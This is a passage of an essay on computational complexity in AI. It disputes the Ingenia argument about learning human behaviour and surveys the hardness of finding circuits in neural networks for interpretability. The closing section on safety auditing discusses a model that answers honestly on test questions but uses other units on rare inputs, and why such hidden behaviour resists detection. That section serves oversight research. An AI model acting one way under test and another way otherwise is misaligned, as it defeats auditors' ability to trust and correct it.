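Guerzhoy's dilemma is a good challenge to anyone who thinks making minds is intractable, but it gives little reason to doubt P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP, some instances of NP-hard problems are hard, but the instance evolution solved need not have been one of them. Evolution also had no target, so many other kinds of mind might have counted as a success, whereas AI-by-Learning requires a match with one species.

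Van Rooij, Patricia Rich and colleagues had warned in 2020 that crediting evolution only shifts the intractability to an earlier process. The warning is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with the Ingenia argument, because van Rooij usually advises revising any theory that implies that a real system solves an intractable problem. Every child comes to behave like a human being within a few years, from limited experience and with a brain that evolution shaped. If AI-by-Learning were an accurate description of that process, her own advice would be to revise it. AI-by-Learning most obviously omits inductive bias. The theorem does not address whether engineers can find a bias as good as a child's, or extract one from the records people leave behind.

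### Size and growth

Exponential growth may not matter for situations of the size people deal with. A method that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps and one that takes 2^n steps are both exponential, and the Ingenia theorem does not distinguish between them. But for situations of 10,000 bits, the first needs about a thousand steps and the second about 10^3010.

Real situations can be large. Fortnow estimates that leading models can take in about a million tokens at once, at three to four bytes each, which is 24 to 32 million bits. At that size, even 2^(n/1,000) steps would be infeasible. But most of a situation usually doesn't affect what a person does next, so far fewer bits may matter.

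The theorem concerns how the computation required grows with problem size. Success at a fixed size cannot refute it, because the steep growth may begin only at larger sizes. For the same reason, the theorem cannot rule out success at any fixed size. Repeated success at larger and larger sizes would not refute the theorem either, but it would be evidence against the claim that human behaviour is one of the hard distributions.

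### How human-like current systems are

Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless predict that existing systems "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately" and do not meet even the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe for written conversation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible replies of 20 words. Even if 10^40 of them were acceptable, a reply chosen at random would be acceptable only once in 10^54 tries. A chatbot that replied acceptably to one message in a thousand would therefore beat chance by almost exactly 0.1 percentage points. That is enough to meet the standard if ε is 1/n and n, the length of a situation in bits, is more than 1,000.

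Controlled tests also go against the prediction, at least for short conversations. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. Judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona and 36% of the time without that instruction. A perfect imitation would score 50%, so judges found the machine with a persona more convincing than the people. But five minutes of small talk covers very little of human behaviour.

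Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is a more direct attempt to learn how people behave. They fine-tuned a language model on more than ten million choices that about 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did. Van Rooij and Guest allow for such success on narrow tasks but maintain that AI systems "cannot scale".

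The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues objected that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people typically manage about seven. A system can therefore fail to behave like a person by performing better at a task, so evidence that it is unlike us is not evidence that it is incapable. The failure still matters a great deal to cognitive scientists who want to use such a system as a model of the mind.

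A model that predicts behaviour well in simple experiments may also fail in richer settings. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025) describes research on how people find their way to goals. Earlier studies used worlds of only about 13 locations, where planning a route from scratch takes so little effort that it looks the same as recalling one worked out in advance. Researchers could tell the two apart only in larger worlds. Carvalho and Lampinen want the same model to predict behaviour across increasingly natural settings, including some that are new to both the model and the participants. Such a test would be more relevant to the claim that AI systems cannot scale than either short conversations or the experiments used to train Centaur.

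## How hard it is to find circuits in neural networks

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every number in it, but this does not show how the network produces its behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work this out, and much of it consists of looking for circuits. A circuit is a set of units and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. For example, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that a small language model uses to close quoted text in computer code with the matching quotation mark. One unit detects the opening mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to where the quotation ends.

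Researchers hope to use circuits to predict how a model will behave on new inputs, to fix its faults, and to check that it is safe. Some cognitive scientists also hope to extract theories of language or vision from trained networks.

The number of possible circuits doubles with every added unit, but a search can be easy even with a huge number of candidates. For example, there are exponentially many ways to connect a set of towns by cable, yet a simple algorithm quickly finds the cheapest. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) therefore examines how the computation needed to answer exact questions about circuits grows with the size of the network.

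### The queries

The results concern multilayer perceptrons, simple networks with units arranged in layers. Each unit adds a fixed number, its bias, to the sum of its weighted inputs, then outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results are also relevant to searches for circuits of individual units in transformers.

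A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when every other unit is removed. A local query requires this for one given input, and a global query requires it for every possible input. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer units. Suppose that units A and B are sufficient together but not separately, and that unit C is sufficient alone. Then A and B form a minimal circuit but not a minimum one, because C alone has fewer units.

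Other queries involve interventions. Ablation removes units, clamping fixes their activity at a chosen value, and patching replaces it with activity recorded while the network processed a different input. In the table, u is the largest number of units the researcher will accept.

| Query | What the researcher wants | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | At most u units that reproduce the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
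| Small minimal circuit | The same, with no smaller sufficient circuit inside it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Minimal circuit of any size | A minimal circuit, however large | Open | Open |
| Ablation or clamping | At most u units that change the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching | At most u units that produce the other input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit | At most u units that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
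| Robustness | Whether the output survives the loss of any u units from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting | The number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Quasi-minimal circuit | A sufficient circuit with one unit known to be essential to it | Polynomial time | Open |
| Concept units | Units that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

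An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, and a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to it. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample showing that the answer is "no". The class Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and probably harder problems too. A globally sufficient circuit in a network with 100 binary inputs must be right on about 10^30 combinations of input values, and nobody knows a fast way to check that in general. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is at least as hard as determining whether one exists.

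Researchers can translate an NP-complete query into a problem about logical formulas and use existing solvers, which often work well on large cases. Global sufficiency queries probably can't be translated this way. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between local and global queries partly explains why a circuit can match a network on test data but not on other inputs.

### Why small circuits are hard to find

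The hardness proof for local sufficient circuits is a reduction from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k nodes that are all linked to one another. For any graph, Adolfi and colleagues construct a network with one input unit, a unit for each node, a unit for each link and one output unit. The input unit switches on every node unit. A link unit comes on only if the units for both of its nodes are on. The output unit comes on only if at least k(k − 1)/2 link units are on, which is the number of links in a clique of k nodes.

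If k = 4, the output unit needs six active link units. A circuit of at most 12 units that keeps the output on must include the input unit, the output unit and at least six link units, which leaves room for at most four node units. Four nodes can have six links among them only if every pair is linked. The network therefore contains such a circuit exactly when the graph contains a clique of four, so a fast method for finding small circuits would also find cliques quickly.

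This network has four layers, one input, one output and no weight above 1, however large the graph is. The size of the circuit depends only on k, and the clique problem is W[1]-hard for k, so finding a small circuit remains hard even in a shallow network. A network of 1,000 units has about 2 × 10^27 possible sets of 12 units to check. Every query in the table with a hardness result also stays hard when the network's depth, its number of outputs, its largest weight and the number u are all small at once. Limiting the total number of units would help, but only because the whole network would then be small.

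Accepting a slightly larger circuit does not help either. Suppose a fast method always found a circuit within ten units of the minimum. Adolfi and colleagues join 11 copies of the hard part of a network into a larger one. Since the method adds at most ten extra units in total, it must find a minimum circuit in at least one copy, which solves the original problem exactly. They also rule out fast methods that can get within any chosen percentage of the minimum. For sufficient circuits, this leaves open a fast method that guarantees a circuit of, say, at most twice the minimum size.

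These results concern the circuit's size. Most researchers accept a circuit whose output is only close to the network's, but Adolfi and colleagues leave that kind of approximation to future work.

### A weaker query with a fast answer

A quasi-minimal circuit is sufficient and contains at least one known "breaking point", a unit without which the circuit fails. Its other units may be superfluous.

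A network of 100 units has 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30, which is too many to test. To find a quasi-minimal circuit, the researcher instead puts the units in some order and considers removing them one after another. The output is correct with no units removed and wrong with all 100 removed, so at some step removing one more unit must change the output from correct to wrong. Binary search finds such a step by repeatedly halving the range of steps.

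Suppose the output is wrong with 50 units removed, right with 25, right with 37, wrong with 43, right with 40, right with 41, and wrong with 42. After these seven tests, the researcher knows that the 59 units left after 41 removals are sufficient and that the 42nd unit is a breaking point. A network of a million units would need only 20 tests.

The result is a set of units that produces the behaviour on this input, along with a breaking point where one can intervene to disable that set. But most of the 59 units may contribute nothing, and a circuit of five units may exist elsewhere. Removing the breaking point from the full network may also change nothing, because other units can produce the behaviour instead. Removing units in order of apparent importance, starting with the least important, can make the circuit smaller, but this is not guaranteed.

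Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. In their example, a network with inputs x and y has six units, which compute y, x, x, x⊕y, x⊕y and 0, where ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is 1". The network combines all six with ⊕, so the repeated terms cancel and it outputs y.

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Tests for 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
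| Quasi-minimal | At least one unit is essential | Units 1 to 5 | 7 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks the circuit | Units 1, 2 and 3 | About 5,000 at most |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks the circuit | Units 2 and 4 | 100, if adding units never breaks a working circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer units | Unit 1 | Exponentially many by exhaustive search |

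The circuit made of units 1, 2 and 3 is only locally minimal, because removing units 2 and 3 together leaves unit 1, which works alone. "Subset-minimal" means the same as "minimal" in the work of Adolfi and colleagues. They prove that finding a small minimal circuit is hard, but leave open whether finding one of any size is hard.

### The link with the tractable cognition thesis

In 2008, van Rooij recommended searching for parameters that make a hard problem manageable, and Todd Wareham helped apply this method to both analogy and circuits. But the circuit results concern what researchers can find out, not what minds can compute, and the proofs do not assume the tractable cognition thesis. A network that is hard to explain can still be easy to run, since a perceptron runs in time proportional to its number of connections.

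This work began with brains, when Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, proved that "circuit cracking" remains hard even for an experimenter who has a complete wiring map and can observe and disturb every part. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, extended this result to finding the smallest locally and globally sufficient circuits in perceptrons. They argued that full access to artificial networks therefore does not provide a shortcut to theories of the mind. They cite the Ingenia argument as a parallel barrier, but their proofs do not use it.

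### Trained networks and worst cases

The hard networks in these proofs encode graph problems, and nobody has shown that training produces networks like them. The Ingenia argument has a similar gap between arbitrary data and human behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion, saying their theorems "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. They accept that trained networks may have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they doubt it because existing methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that fail stricter tests.

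Conflicting results from different circuit-finding methods are weak evidence of computational hardness, because the methods may measure different things. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared two ways of disabling the same units in language models: setting their activity to zero and replacing it with activity from other inputs. The two methods gave completely conflicting results for those units, and faster computation would not resolve the conflict.

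### Methods in use

Practical methods avoid the exact problem. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, tries removing connections one at a time and leaves out those that barely affect the output. Adolfi and colleagues point out that such a procedure is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain both why it succeeds and why the circuits it finds contain unnecessary parts. Newer methods use gradients to estimate the effect of many removals at once.

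These methods are improving quickly. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained a system to score the importance of each component and beat the next-best method by 46% to 343%, depending on the model and benchmark. Earlier methods were therefore far from the best possible. Without a fast way to find the best circuit, nobody can say how much better the methods could get.

Another approach produces attribution graphs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes how researchers build a replacement model that represents the network's activity as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. For a single prompt, the graph records how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) found that intervening on the features and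 paths in such graphs changed the output much more than intervening on random ones. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) found that correct answers tend to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers unfaithful to their sources, and used this difference to detect the unfaithful ones.

These graphs are useful even though they are not minimal, but each one describes the replacement model, which may differ from the original network. *DifFRACT* (2026) tests for such differences in an image generator by disabling a feature in the original network and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

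### Changing the network or the guarantee

Gao and colleagues made circuits easier to find by changing how they trained the network. They forced most of the weights in their language models to be zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest model. On 20 simple programming tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Disabling everything outside a task's circuit preserved performance on that task, while disabling only the circuit severely reduced performance.

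One circuit estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that long lists would dilute the signal and cause errors. The prediction held, even in ordinary models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism.

Finding circuits in sparse networks is still hard in the worst case. The clique network is itself sparse. For a graph with 100 nodes and 1,000 links, only about 3% of its possible connections are nonzero. Sparsity helps because it changes what training produces. But sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that many single weights in such models have a meaning,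 unlike those in ordinary models.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead trains models on the kinds of altered input that researchers later use to explain them. Without this training, an experiment that hides some of the words may put a model in a state that never occurred in training.

Hadad and colleagues kept ordinary networks but strengthened the guarantee. Their method proves that a circuit stays close to the network for every input in a small region around each test input, which is more than a local query requires and far less than a global one does. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, only 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed close to the network throughout the region, compared with all of those found by the new method. The circuits were of similar size, but the new method took about 50 minutes to find one instead of a quarter of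 a second. The experiments used small vision networks, and current verification tools cannot handle the largest models. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit itself stays the same under limited changes to the examples used to find it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with unlimited computing power, a search for circuits might not yield a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They could test every circuit in a network this small, and 85 reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each of the 85 could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not leave only one explanation. Networks trained on several tasks at once had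 fewer explanations, so the problem might be less severe in larger models, but the number of explanations also rose steeply with network size.

The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but circuits found using words of one frequency also worked for words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. This suggests that the differences come from the extraction method, not separate mechanisms.

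*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, found circuits for the same behaviour that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of selected groups of units and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. When a behaviour has many circuits, it is easier to find one, but each is weaker evidence about how the network works. There is also no fast general way to count them, because counting sufficient circuits is #P-complete.

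### Checking AI systems for safety

A circuit can be good evidence that a model has a fault. Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they can intervene on it and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket counter. The complexity results do not prevent this.

Showing that a fault is absent is much harder. An auditor might find the circuit behind a model's honest answers on a set of test questions, but the model might use other units on a rare input. Ruling that out for every input is a global query, which the practical methods above do not solve. Removing a dangerous ability is similarly difficult, because the auditor has to disable every circuit that could produce it. This requires finding a necessary circuit, and finding a small one is NP-hard even for a single input.

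Narrower checks are feasible. An auditor who suspects 20 particular units can test every combination of them on a given input in about a million runs. Checking robustness is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of suspected units, however large the rest of the network is.

An auditor should also ask how the developer found a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a common way of testing circuits, which keeps all the outgoing connections of each selected component, overstated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They recommend testing only the selected connections. They also recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.
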